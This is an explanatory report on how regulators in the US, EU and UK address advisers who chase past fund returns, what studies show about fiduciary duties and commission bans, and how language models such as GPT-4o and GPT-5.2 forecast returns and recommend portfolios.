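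In May 2023 the European Commission proposed changes to these rules, called the Retail Investment Strategy, in the form of a directive and a regulation. The Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026), addressed to the EU's securities regulator, describes the directive's main additions. Firms would have had to assess whether a product gave value for money by comparing its costs and performance with those of similar products, and to exclude products that compared very badly. Inducements, meaning commissions and other benefits that firms receive for selling products, would have had to bring the client a tangible benefit and be proportionate to the value of the product and the service.

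Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, and the Commission planned for most of the detailed rules to apply from July 2029. But on November 12, 2026, Parliament rejected the directive by 15 votes, as Renew Europe's *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026) reports. Its final approval was supposed to be a formality, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger*. Parliament did pass the regulation, which adds a "Product at a glance" section to the information document that accompanies many retail products. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, Parliament's lead negotiator, said the vote would indefinitely delay the directive's rule on influencers who promote investments.

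Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, reports that EFAMA, the fund industry's association, had asked members to vote down the directive because of the compliance burden. BETTER FINANCE, which represents individual investors, considered even the weakened text better than the existing rules. For now, MiFID II still applies without the directive's changes.

The value-for-money and inducement tests would probably not have helped the 60-year-old much anyway. Last year's best technology fund compares well with similar funds almost by definition, at least on recent performance. An adviser who receives no inducement passes the inducement test.

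### The United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, the UK kept suitability rules derived from MiFID II. In July 2023, its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) added the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover products, price and value, customers' understanding, and support.

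In the 60-year-old's case, the suitability rules apply first, and the duty to avoid foreseeable harm supports them. A large loss in a single-sector fund is foreseeable, even if nobody can say when it will come. However, the Duty does not protect customers from risks that the firm reasonably believed they had understood and accepted. A supervisor would therefore want to know what the adviser told the client about possible losses, as well as what was in the client's profile.

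Good faith rules out exploiting customers' behavioral biases to create demand. This could apply to a firm that promotes last year's top performer because it knows that people expect past returns to continue, but it doesn't apply to an adviser who shares that bias.

The Consumer Duty also requires firms to monitor the outcomes their customers get. A firm that does this well might notice that one adviser's clients keep buying funds that have just had a good year, whatever the adviser's motive. But this depends on how the firm defines a good outcome. If it looks mainly at recent returns, it will count the technology trade as a good outcome until the sector falls.

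### When the case is less clear

Even if the fund is cheap, it is too risky for this client. SEC staff say that brokers and advisers must always consider cost, but can't satisfy their duty just by recommending the cheapest option. With a low fee, though, a supervisor can't point to high cost, which is one of the easier problems to prove.

If the adviser earns nothing extra from a trade, the rules on conflicts of interest barely apply, but the duties of care and suitability still apply in full. However, because the adviser has no such financial motive, the supervisor has one less reason to examine that trade among thousands of others.

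The answer changes most when the client asks for the fund unprompted and the firm only carries out the order.

| Regime | Duty that catches the original case | If the client asks and the firm gives no advice |
|---|---|---|
| US broker | Care obligation | Regulation Best Interest's duty of care does not apply |
| US investment adviser | Duty of care | The duty still covers any account the adviser manages or monitors |
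| EU firm | Suitability assessment | For an ordinary fund, the firm need not assess the client, but must tell them so |
| UK firm | Suitability assessment and avoiding foreseeable harm | No suitability assessment, but the Consumer Duty still applies |

A US broker's duties therefore depend on whether the broker made a recommendation. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* makes this the deciding question for trades in self-directed accounts, and the same question will matter when customers connect their own AI agents. FINRA's suitability rule does not define "recommendation", and FINRA decides from the facts and circumstances. A broker who places a client's order for a fund without comment probably hasn't made a recommendation. A broker who tells the client that the fund is a great choice may well have made one, and would then owe the duty of care even if the client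 raised the idea.

### Past performance in advertising

A client who asks for last year's best fund may have seen its return in an advertisement. Regulators allow firms to advertise past returns but restrict how they present them. In the United States, a mutual fund advertisement that gives performance must include average annual returns over one, five and ten years, or since launch if the fund is younger. It must also state that past performance does not guarantee future results. The SEC's marketing rule for investment advisers generally requires returns for the same three periods, shown with equal prominence, and requires returns after fees wherever the advertisement shows returns before fees. FINRA's rule on communications has long barred brokers from implying that past performance will recur.

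Under MiFID II, firms in the EU must not make past performance the most prominent feature of a communication. Performance figures must cover the last five years, or the product's whole life if shorter, in complete 12-month periods. Firms must include a prominent warning that past performance is not a reliable indicator of future results. The UK has similar rules.

Longer periods make it harder to advertise one lucky year, but they still include that year. Suppose a technology fund earned 5% a year for nine years and then 40% last year. Its advertisement would show 40% over one year, 11.2% a year over five years, and 8.1% a year over ten. All three figures are accurate, but an investor could easily read them as three separate pieces of evidence that the fund is good, even though last year accounts for everything above 5%.

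These rules also cover only what firms communicate, so an adviser can include every required figure and warning and still choose the fund because of the 40%.

### What FINRA's examiners find

FINRA's annual oversight report (2025) lists problems its staff found when reviewing brokers' compliance with Regulation Best Interest. The list is a selection without counts, so it doesn't show how common any problem is.

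Several of the failures of care resemble those in the 60-year-old's case. Brokers recommended complex or risky products that did not match the customer's profile, or put more of a customer's money into them than the firm's own limits allowed. They told customers to replace mutual funds or other products without considering surrender charges, taxes and other costs. Some recommended too many trades. Others did not compare costs, or did not keep the profile information needed to check their reasoning.

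Examiners also criticized firms for investigating an offering inadequately, for example by relying only on their experience with the issuer's earlier offerings. This resembles return chasing, because the firm relies on a good record instead of examining the investment itself. None of the listed findings on Regulation Best Interest concerns a broker who simply expected a fund's high returns to continue.

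Many of the other findings concern paperwork. Some firms' policies restated the rule without explaining how to follow it. For instance, a policy might tell brokers to consider costs and alternatives but not how to do so. Firms also failed to follow up when a broker wrote the same rationale for different types of customers or gave a generic rationale for recommending an account.

FINRA also found that some brokers had sent false or misleading promotions through their mobile apps' push notifications, including claims that amounted to promises.

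### The mistake that can pass

The 60-year-old's case is easy because the client is cautious and the adviser moved all of the money. Suppose instead that the client is 35, has a high tolerance for risk, and won't need the money for 30 years. The same adviser compares three technology funds, records their fees, explains that the investment could halve, and recommends the one that did best last year, earning nothing extra for it. This recommendation would probably pass under every regime described here, although the adviser made it for the same bad reason, the fund's recent returns.

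It would probably pass for the 60-year-old too if the adviser moved only $40,000. A 50% fall would then cost the client $20,000, or 5% of their savings, which even a cautious person might accept. The duties limit how much a mistaken belief can harm a particular client, but checking compliance with them doesn't reliably reveal the belief.

The rules on conflicts can't fill this gap. Regulation Best Interest defines a conflict as an interest that might incline a broker, "consciously or unconsciously," to make a recommendation that is not disinterested. An unconscious influence therefore counts only if it comes from an interest. An adviser who puts their own savings into the fund they recommend may have no such interest and still be wrong about the fund.

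The standard for judging a trade is also loose for retail clients. In its interpretation, the SEC expects advisers to understand an institution's investment mandate, but for a retail client it refers only to an investment profile. A profile that says "growth, high risk tolerance" has no target weights, so buying last year's winner doesn't violate any. The working test for harmful return chasing, which compares a trade with the client's mandate, needs more detail than these rules require firms to collect.

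A good reply to this criticism is that the adviser's belief must have a reasonable basis. The SEC staff's list of factors to consider includes an investment's expected returns and its likely performance in different market conditions. An adviser whose forecast rests only on last year's return may not have a reasonable basis for it, particularly given the evidence that fund performance rarely persists. A supervisor could ask for the reason behind the forecast and reject one that cites only past gains. On this reading, regulators need to enforce the existing duty of care more than they need a new rule.

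The SEC has penalized advisers for violating their duty of care. In settled cases against Rothschild Investment Corp. and Cowen Prime Advisors in 2021 and O.N. Investment Management Company in 2022, it found that the advisers had violated this duty by failing to consider other available money market funds that cost less. In 2016 the SEC also held Larry Grossman, the principal of an advisory firm, liable over his recommendations of offshore funds. The SEC's interpretation cites that case as an example of action against advisers who recommend securities without a reasonable investigation.

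These cases show that the duty of care can be enforced, but they don't fully support the reply. The three firms, or their affiliates, generally received a share of revenue from the money market funds they chose, so they also had a conflict of interest. Money market funds are also so alike that a cheaper one is usually better. An adviser who chose a technology fund can say that they considered an index fund but expected the technology fund to do better. The SEC would then have to show that the forecast was unreasonable when the adviser made it, and a later fall in the fund's price wouldn't prove that.

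The ban on excessive trading can apply to some return chasing without any argument about forecasts. FINRA looks at an account's turnover (a year's purchases divided by its average value), its cost-equity ratio (the return it must earn just to cover its costs), and whether the broker moves in and out of the same investments. A common rule of thumb treats an annual turnover above six as a sign of excessive trading. Moving a whole portfolio into the latest winner every month produces a turnover of about 12, well above that threshold, but doing so only every January produces a turnover of about one and, if the trades carry no commission, almost no trading costs. The Canadian advisers traded even less than that in their own accounts, so a test for excessive trading would have missed most of their return chasing.

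Comparing clients would probably catch more return chasing. Some firms use alerts for an adviser who sells the same product to many retail customers, which FINRA's report lists as an effective practice. If an adviser recommends last year's best technology fund to a cautious 60-year-old and a bold 35-year-old with the same written rationale, the clients' profiles can't explain both purchases. Each file might pass on its own, but together they suggest that the adviser's belief about the fund is driving the advice.

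## Have stricter duties improved the advice clients get?

Stricter duties and limits on commissions have steered clients into cheaper products and, according to the best US study, raised their returns slightly. It is still unknown whether they reduce return chasing, because the main studies measured costs, product types, risk-adjusted returns or misconduct, not how closely purchases follow past performance.

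Even the simpler outcomes are hard to attribute to a rule. US fund fees had been falling for two decades before most of these rules took effect, so comparing fees before and after the rules would overstate their effect. The better studies compare advisers, products or places affected by a rule with similar ones that weren't.

### Annuities and fiduciary duty

Much of the US evidence comes from annuities, insurance contracts that people use to save for retirement and can later draw an income from. In a variable annuity, clients' savings go into funds, so their value moves with the market. Insurers pay brokers a commission for each sale. The contracts are complicated, and clients can't easily tell a good one from a bad one.

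Courts in some US states, but not others, hold brokers to a fiduciary duty under common law, which judges develop case by case. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used this difference to study individual sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out only after a period of saving. They compared sales in counties on either side of state borders, where clients and local economies are similar. Investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty in every state, so their sales provide a second comparison.

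The duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. Over ten years, $100,000 grows by about $3,900 more at 5.25% than at 5%. Clients on both sides of the border were buying annuities, so the gain came from better annuities. The result doesn't show whether some of these clients should have bought an index fund instead.

The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%, which makes the result harder to interpret because a duty can raise the average quality of advice in two ways. It can make bad advice more expensive to give, for example by exposing the broker to lawsuits. It can also raise the fixed cost of being in business, through compliance staff and paperwork, and so keep some firms out of the market regardless of how well they would have advised clients. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate these effects and found that both mattered.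 In their simulations, making the duty stricter continued to improve advice.

*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) examines variable annuity sales around the US Labor Department's 2016 fiduciary rule, which would have held brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales were roughly five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. After the department proposed the rule, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%. Brokers sold cheaper ones instead, and insurers made relatively more low-expense annuities available.

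The main outcome here is cost, and the design is weaker than the border comparison because the rule covered the whole country, so something else could have turned buyers against expensive annuities at the same time. This is likely, given what happened with mutual funds. Morningstar found that less money went into funds with unusually high sales charges after the department first proposed the rule in 2015. But in InvestmentNews' *Morningstar: DOL fiduciary rule reduces inflows to mutual funds with high loads*, Morningstar's Aron Szapiro also credited the industry's shift toward low-cost funds since the financial crisis and the growing number of advisers who already had to act in clients' best interests.

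Yuan (2025), in *From Conflict to Trust*, used both the differences between states before 2016 and the arrival of the federal rule to study the effect of a fiduciary duty. Yuan found that the duty significantly reduced misconduct by brokers, but return chasing seldom counts as misconduct.

### The end of the Labor Department's rules

The 2016 rule never took full effect, because a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. The department tried again in April 2024 with the Retirement Security Rule, but two federal courts in Texas vacated it. On March 18, 2026, the department said it would formally remove the rule and would not replace it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026). The removal took effect on April 20. The International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary*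 (2026) reports that the department is still considering whether to issue further guidance.

Under a 1975 test that now applies again, someone who advises on retirement money for a fee is a fiduciary only if they meet all five conditions. These include giving advice regularly and a shared understanding that the advice will be a primary basis for the client's decisions. One-time advice to move savings out of an employer's retirement plan often fails the regularity condition, though it can involve most of what a person has saved. The 2024 rule would have covered this advice.

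Regulation Best Interest protects a client when a broker recommends a fund or a variable annuity, but not when an insurance agent recommends a fixed annuity that is not a security. Gaps like this let sellers keep working under a different regulator. *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) examines this problem among brokers with poor records after FINRA tightened its rules on them. A study that follows only one regulator's brokers misses those who move, so it can make a rule look more effective than it was.

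### Bans and cuts to commissions

Other countries have changed advisers' pay directly. The UK and the Netherlands banned sales commissions on investments (SAFE Finance Blog, *Commission bans*, 2020). The UK ban took effect at the end of 2012 as part of the Retail Distribution Review, and advisers there now have to agree a fee with the client.

The consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the results of the commission ban for the Financial Conduct Authority in *Retail Distribution Review: Post Implementation Review* (2014). It found that advisers sold fewer of the products that had paid high commissions and more of those that had paid little or nothing. Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commissions. Clients now had to pay for advice separately, however, so their total bill fell by less than the product charges did. These findings cover only the type and cost of products.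 The UK also raised advisers' qualification requirements when it introduced the ban, which makes the ban's effect hard to isolate.

A 2013 reform in Israel allows a cleaner test, because the government cut the commissions that funds paid for distribution by different amounts for different types of fund. *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice* (Sokolinski, 2022) compares funds that faced large cuts with funds that faced small ones over the same period. Fund expenses fell substantially, and more money came in as a result. Funds with price-sensitive investors received 35% larger inflows. Sokolinski's explanation is that cheaper distribution led funds to compete on price.

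The outcomes measured here were cost and the amount invested. The inflows are encouraging if people were moving out of expensive funds or idle cash, but they don't show when investors bought or why.

### Regulation Best Interest

No published study seems to have separated the effect of Regulation Best Interest from that of other changes at the time. The rule took effect in June 2020, months after the pandemic crash, and it covered brokers across the United States, leaving few unaffected brokers to compare with. Several states have also copied it into their own securities laws, according to the Insured Retirement Institute's *The Report on the Effectiveness of the SEC's Regulation Best Interest* (2025), so comparing states is of limited use.

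The available surveys are not very encouraging. State regulators examined 443 firms about a year after Reg BI took effect. InvestmentNews' *State regulators: Reg BI fails to curb conflicts of interest* (2021) reports that brokerages had increased their offerings of "complex, costly and risky products" by 11%, and that 65% of them were not discussing cheaper or less risky products with customers. These figures don't show what brokers would have done without the rule, or how customers' investments turned out.

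Morningstar (2021) surveyed advisers in September 2020 and received 811 responses. Those who earned commissions were less likely than those on level fees to name fund costs among their top three priorities when making recommendations. So pay was still related to what advisers said they cared about under the new rule. The difference may have been larger before the rule, but a single survey can't show whether it was.

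### What the results imply for return chasing

Clients' costs can fall without any drop in return chasing. Suppose a commission ban leads an adviser to replace a fund that charges 2% a year with an ETF that charges 0.5%. The client saves 1.5 percentage points a year. But if the adviser still picks whichever sector ETF did best last year, the client is still chasing returns, now in a product that is easier to trade.

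Risk-adjusted return is a better measure, because habitually buying after prices have risen should eventually lower it. But the 0.25 points that Bhattacharya and colleagues found could come entirely from lower fees and better contract terms.

A rule that changes how advisers are paid should stop them from chasing returns to earn commissions, such as by moving a client into last year's winner, but it should not deter advisers who believe in the strategy. The Canadian advisers who bought recent winners for themselves, and kept doing so after they stopped advising, would presumably have recommended them without commissions too. Advisers might even cater to clients more, since those who depend on clients' fees have a strong reason to keep them happy.

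Commissions can also discourage advisers from chasing returns. The Canadian Securities Administrators, the umbrella body for Canada's provincial regulators, asked for research on whether commissions influence fund sales. The resulting study, *A Dissection of Mutual Fund Fees, Flows, and Performance* (Cumming, Johan and Zhang, 2015), found that commissions attracted money to funds and made those flows less sensitive to past performance. This is bad from a regulator's point of view, because a poor fund can keep selling if it pays advisers enough. But it also means that an adviser with a commission to earn gives less weight to last year's ranking. Without the commission, an adviser who believes in past returns is freer to follow them.

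This is the closest the evidence comes to measuring return chasing. But it compares funds that paid different commissions, not the same advisers before and after a rule, so it only suggests what a ban would do. Total return chasing could fall after a ban if commissions had mainly encouraged switching, or rise if they had mainly steered clients to the funds that paid most.

Researchers may already have the data to find out. *The Effect of Advisors' Incentives* uses a Spanish investment firm's records of how much each client moved into or out of each fund from 2015 to 2020, and what the client's adviser earned from that fund. The EU's MiFID II rules disrupted these payments in 2018. Applying the percentile measure from the Canadian research to these records would show whether purchases followed past returns less closely after advisers' pay changed.

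If clients' purchases averaged the 60th percentile, as in Canada, and a change in pay lowered that to the 58th, pay would account for about two of the ten points above random choice. Advisers' beliefs, their catering to clients and clients' own habits would account for most of the rest. To measure the effect of pay, a researcher would still have to follow the same advisers over time, because a ban also changes which advisers stay in the business.

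### Small clients who lose their adviser

Opponents of stricter duties argue that they drive small clients away from advice, and there is good evidence for this. *Investor Protections and Stock Market Participation* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues, 2022) examined a reform that increased oversight of fund advisers in five of Canada's ten provinces. Households there used less advice, held less in mutual funds and kept more in cash than they otherwise would have. People who hold cash aren't chasing returns, but they miss the higher returns that stocks usually earn over long periods.

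*Fiduciary Duty in the Municipal Bonds Market* (2024) suggests that small clients benefit less from stricter duties even when the average client gains. It covers the fiduciary duty that federal law placed on advisers who help states and towns issue bonds. Borrowing costs fell overall, and big issuers benefited most. Small issuers' costs did not fall, and they paid more if their main adviser left the market.

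The UK evidence on access to advice is mixed. In 2014 Europe Economics found little sign that advice had become much less available, and most advisers were willing to take on more clients. The *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), by the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, found more cause for concern. The share of advice firms that required a portfolio of more than £100,000 had risen from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. About two-thirds of retail investment products were sold without advice, up from around 40% before the ban. Some of these buyers had chosen to move to online platforms. But explicit fees make advice hard to sell to people with little money, because a £1,000 fee is 0.5% of a £200,000 portfolio and 10% of a £10,000 one.

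How much a client loses by losing access to an adviser depends on how good the advice was. The net benefit estimated for Canadian clients, 0.1% to 0.3% a year, is worth only C$24 to C$71 a year to a client with the median account, so losing the adviser would do that client little harm. If the extra cost of advice fell by one percentage point, the same client would gain at least C$250 a year from having an adviser, and losing access would matter much more.

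The objection is strongest against rules that mainly add fixed costs. The Canadian reform included capital requirements and compliance procedures, which cost a firm money whether its advice is good or bad. Firms with many small accounts have the most trouble recovering those costs. Israel's reform cut commissions instead, and people there put more money into funds.

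## Do language models chase returns?

Language models released in 2024 and 2025 extrapolate strongly when researchers show them past returns and ask for a forecast. The evidence that language models chase returns when advising a client is much weaker. Recent models mostly recommend diversified funds and then leave the portfolio alone as prices move.

A language model earns no commission and has no savings, so researchers cannot give it the tests that separated the influence of pay from that of belief among Canadian advisers. But they can ask the same model for thousands of forecasts, each in a fresh session with no memory of the earlier ones, which they could not do with a person.

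### Ranking ten stocks

The most detailed test reuses Forcerank, an online contest whose players ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do over the next week. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rank the stocks in 1,283 of these contests from 2016 and 2017. They gave the model each stock's returns over the previous twelve weeks, but not the company's name.

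They then estimated loadings on past returns, much as Greenwood and Shleifer did with survey answers, scoring the top stock 10 and the bottom one 1:

| Return in | Loading, contest players | Loading, GPT-4o | Loading, actual return in the next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest week | 12.62 | 38.84 | 1.15 (not significant) |
| One week earlier | 2.31 | 2.94 | −3.06 |
| Two weeks earlier | 2.18 | 1.92 | −3.90 |
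| Three weeks earlier | 2.58 | 0.87 (not significant) | −2.80 (weakly significant) |

If a stock's return in the latest week was 10 percentage points higher, GPT-4o ranked it about 3.9 places higher and the players about 1.3 places higher. The last column concerns returns instead of places, so only its signs are comparable with those in the other columns.

High returns one to three weeks before the latest week tended to precede lower returns, while high returns five and six weeks earlier tended to precede higher ones. The latest week's return had no reliable effect. A sensible forecaster therefore had no reason to bet against every recent winner or to give the latest week so much weight.

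When Chen and colleagues used ranks instead of returns, they found that GPT-4o's forecast rankings nearly copied the previous week's rankings. A stock that had finished one place higher in the latest week ranked 0.91 places higher in the model's forecast, compared with 0.30 places in the players' forecasts. The model's rankings had a correlation of 0.28 with the players'. In both sets of forecasts, stocks ranked higher tended to do worse afterward, and this relationship was most reliable for the part of each ranking that past returns explained.

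The comparison with people is a bit unfair because the players knew which companies they were ranking and could read the news, while GPT-4o had only past returns. To check whether this explained the result, Chen and colleagues added market data, such as trading volume and the 52-week high, and company accounts, such as revenue and profit margins. The loading on the latest week stayed between 36 and 38. The model still didn't have the companies' names or any news, so I wouldn't conclude from these numbers that it extrapolates three times as much as a person would in the same position.

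The players reacted more to losses than to gains, but for the latest week GPT-4o reacted more to gains, with a loading of 41.1 compared with 36.1 for losses. If this pattern carried over into trading, a model would be somewhat quicker to buy a recent winner than to sell a recent loser.

Look-ahead bias is a risk in any test on old data, because the model may have learned during training what happened next. Chen and colleagues therefore ran simulated contests on returns from before and after GPT-4o's training cutoff. The loading on recent returns was 23.3 before the cutoff and 25.6 after it, so the model's memory of the period doesn't seem to explain the extrapolation.

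### Forecasting the whole market

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o twelve monthly returns of the S&P 500 index and asked whether the stock market would rise, stay flat or fall over the next six months. They did this for 438 months between 1987 and 2024. The model again gave the most weight to the latest month, although past monthly returns didn't predict the next six months in these data.

Forecasts from other companies' models were similar to GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.74 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.67 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also depended on past returns in much the same way. The same was true of forecasts from o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, so extra reasoning didn't remove the tendency to chase returns.

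Extrapolating would be reasonable if the series did trend. Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o distinguishes series that trend from those that don't by simulating returns with different autocorrelations. Autocorrelation measures how each month's return relates to the one before. At 0.9, a good month is usually followed by another good one, and at −0.9 by a bad one.

In such a series, an extra percentage point of return this month changes the expected total return over the next six months by

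ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + ρ⁴ + ρ⁵ + ρ⁶

percentage points, where ρ is the autocorrelation. The sum is about 4.2 when ρ is 0.9, zero when ρ is zero, and about −0.2 when ρ is −0.9. A forecaster who had noticed the pattern would therefore extrapolate in the first case and not in the others. GPT-4o's loading on the latest month was 6.6, 6.4 and 5.9 respectively, so it barely changed. Twelve months isn't much data for estimating an autocorrelation, but a series that alternates between good and bad months almost every time is hard to miss.

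### A second model and a second method

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They showed it twelve months of returns for companies in the S&P 500, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. The test covered 2016 through 2024 and produced 51,724 forecasts.

Before any modification, Qwen's forecast had a loading of 0.394 on the latest month's return. The loading fell to 0.111 for the month before and 0.035 for the month before that, and was still slightly positive for the earliest of the twelve months. For the actual next-month return, the loading on the latest month was −0.048. So when the latest month's return was 10 percentage points higher, Qwen's forecast for the next month was about 3.9 points higher, while the actual return was on average about half a point lower.

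Momentum doesn't justify these forecasts, because Qwen weighted one month far more than any other. The older months didn't predict returns in this sample either. Overall, stocks that Qwen forecast to return 10 points more actually returned about 0.7 points less.

Gao and colleagues also repeated an experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) had run on people. The forecaster sees 40 numbers from a random process,

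xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ρ sets how much of each value carries over into the next and εₜ is a random shock with a standard deviation of 20. The forecaster predicts the next two values, sees the next one, and repeats the task. Each value therefore gets two forecasts, an early one and a revised one. If the forecaster overreacts to new numbers, outcomes tend to fall short of forecasts that have just gone up.

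Qwen overreacted at every level of ρ, and most when ρ was zero. Each number is then pure chance and the best forecast is always zero, yet Qwen's forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, nearly as large as that of the numbers. When Qwen raised a forecast by 10, the outcome was on average about 4.6 below the new forecast. People in the original experiment also overreacted most when past numbers were least informative.

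The wording of the task may have exaggerated this. Gao and colleagues asked Qwen for the expected change from the latest value, because people looking at a chart tend to start from the last point. But a model that answers "no change" is predicting that the latest value will last, which counts as a strong overreaction when the numbers are pure chance. The stock test doesn't have this problem, because the model had to predict the next return directly.

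### Forecasts that are too high

A forecaster can be too optimistic about every investment without favoring recent winners. To measure optimism, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for randomly chosen stocks and obtained 485 usable forecasts for the next month. The forecasts averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% for the returns the model had been shown and 1.12% for the actual next month. Compounded over a year, these are about 27%, 18% and 14%.

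Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative. The model's forecasts were most optimistic for stocks with a poor history, the opposite of return chasing. An adviser with this bias might recommend too much risk overall without recommending last year's best fund.

GPT-4o's forecasts also depended on how Chen and colleagues presented the data. The model forecast returns below the historical average when they showed it a line chart of a stock's prices, but above the average when they showed it a bar chart of the same stock's returns. The difference was 1.76 percentage points a month, which is larger than the average monthly return. In an earlier experiment on people, return charts made forecasts more pessimistic. A model's forecast may therefore depend on whether its data provider supplies prices or returns, even when both contain the same information.

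### What chatbots recommend

Forecasts matter to clients only if they influence advice. *Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) is the study that comes closest to reporting return chasing in chatbots' advice. The researchers told ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that they had $10,000 to invest, and varied the investor's age (15, 30 or 50) and willingness to take risks. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 270 prompts.

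Winder and colleagues measured what they called trend chasing by calculating how much of each portfolio was in the three shares that investors had traded most over the previous three months. The average reached 27.92% for one chatbot, compared with 9% for a global stock index fund.

This measures popularity, not past returns. Investors can trade a share heavily because its price is collapsing, and the shares of very large companies trade heavily all the time. The portfolios also had over 93% of their stock holdings in US companies, compared with 59% in the index fund, and more than half of the money was in single shares or actively managed funds. A chatbot that named famous American companies would score high on this measure even if it had no information about recent returns.

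The differences between investors support that reading. Average holdings of the three shares were as low as 0.67% for cautious investors and as high as 38.18% for those willing to take a lot of risk. The chatbots seem to have treated well-known individual shares as the natural choice for a bold investor, which may be poor advice but isn't necessarily return chasing.

The models are also old. The ChatGPT version was GPT-3.5, and Winder and colleagues collected the main data before July 2023. They later repeated the test with 90 prompts to the August and October 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They again found more trend chasing, by their definition, than in the index fund.

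Newer models have given more conventional advice. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write their own requests for advice. They gave 952 people's requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated clients following its recommendations throughout their lives. Nearly all the simulated clients ended up owning stocks, mostly through diversified funds. Individual shares, cryptocurrency, gold and similar holdings made up only about 1% of recommended portfolios.

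Better models may explain some of this change, but the questions also differed. Winder and colleagues asked for a table of investments with ticker symbols, which encourages a chatbot to name particular securities. Many ordinary people just ask what to do with their savings. An AI agent also needs a ticker symbol to place an order, so the older test may resemble its task more closely than the newer one.

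### Letting past winners grow

Choukhmane and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 seldom told clients to rebalance. They compared the change in each simulated client's share of stocks with the change that price movements alone would have caused. The two moved almost one for one, so the model let portfolios drift. Real households undo about half of the drift, according to an earlier estimate. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra produced similar results to GPT-5.2.

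Drift can greatly increase the share of a portfolio held in past winners. Suppose a client started 2016 with 60% in US stock funds and 40% in taxable bond funds, and over the next decade the stock funds returned 13.3% a year and the bond funds 3.0%, as Morningstar reports for those categories. With no trades, stocks would make up about 80% of the portfolio by the end of 2025. A client who wanted 60% would be taking far more risk than planned, even though neither the client nor the model had bought a fund because it had risen.

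A model that chased returns would recommend raising the share of stocks by more than drift alone would after a good year, and cutting it by more after a bad one. GPT-5.2 did neither, so its behavior isn't return chasing. By leaving portfolios alone, it also avoided selling after a crash. But the test probably gave it little opportunity to chase returns, since the requests were mainly about people's own finances rather than how particular funds had performed.

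Choukhmane and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt that asked for professional advice in the client's best interest and listed the client's current holdings. The model still let the portfolio drift. It tended to advise on where to put new savings instead of what to do with existing investments. This might be reasonable for a one-time question, but it would be a poor way to manage an account for ten years.

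Recent returns could still affect the advice through people's requests. When people mentioned economic conditions, usually because they were worried about inflation or a recession, GPT-5.2 recommended about 2 percentage points less in stocks. That is a sensible response to one worried client, but people probably worry more about recessions after markets have fallen. If so, the model would be advising many clients to reduce their stocks after a loss, like a human adviser who caters to clients.

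### How well the advice fits the client

The main duties on human advisers require them to consider a client's whole situation. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested whether language models do this. The researchers invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently of one another. They asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to build each client a portfolio from the same 20 products, then used simpler statistical models to work out which client characteristics predicted the portfolios.

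Across most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and time horizon mattered much less, and income hardly at all. Ross and Lo measure this concentration by squaring each fact's share of the weight and adding the squares. The result is 1 if one fact has all the weight, and close to zero if many facts share it equally. GPT-4o's allocation to stocks scored 0.78. The GPT-5.4 models generally spread the weight more widely, especially the largest.

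Relying on a client's stated risk tolerance can lead a model to chase returns, because that tolerance may rise along with the market. If it largely determines the portfolio, the model will recommend more stocks after a rally even if it doesn't use past returns. Income, age and retirement date would restrain the advice because a rally doesn't change them, but most of the models gave them little weight.

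Ross and Lo also required the models to search the web before answering. Portfolios became more diversified, but those from the GPT-5.4 models became more alike across clients. The largest GPT-5.4 model referred to current market conditions more often after searching, according to two other language models that judged its explanations. Recent returns could easily influence the advice this way, although Ross and Lo didn't test for that.

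### Models and human advisers

In Ross and Lo's test, the client's profile predicted 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's allocation to stocks, compared with the 12% that Foerster and colleagues found among clients of Canadian advisers. Some of that difference arises because the test's clients were invented and had no history, portfolio or opinions beyond what their profiles contained. Still, a model seems to apply much the same rule to everyone. A mistaken rule would therefore affect all its clients at once, and could lead to herding among agents.

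Rumpf and colleagues (2026), whose results Choukhmane and colleagues summarize, found similar results in a more direct comparison of recommendations from ordinary individuals, professional advisers and language models. The models were far more sensitive to risk preferences than the people were, but their answers also varied a lot at random. Choukhmane and colleagues found similar randomness in GPT-5.2. When they submitted the same request five times, the recommended share of stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points.

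Models also share human advisers' bias of giving men and women different advice. When Choukhmane and colleagues added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical requests, the recommended share in diversified stock funds was about half a percentage point lower for women.

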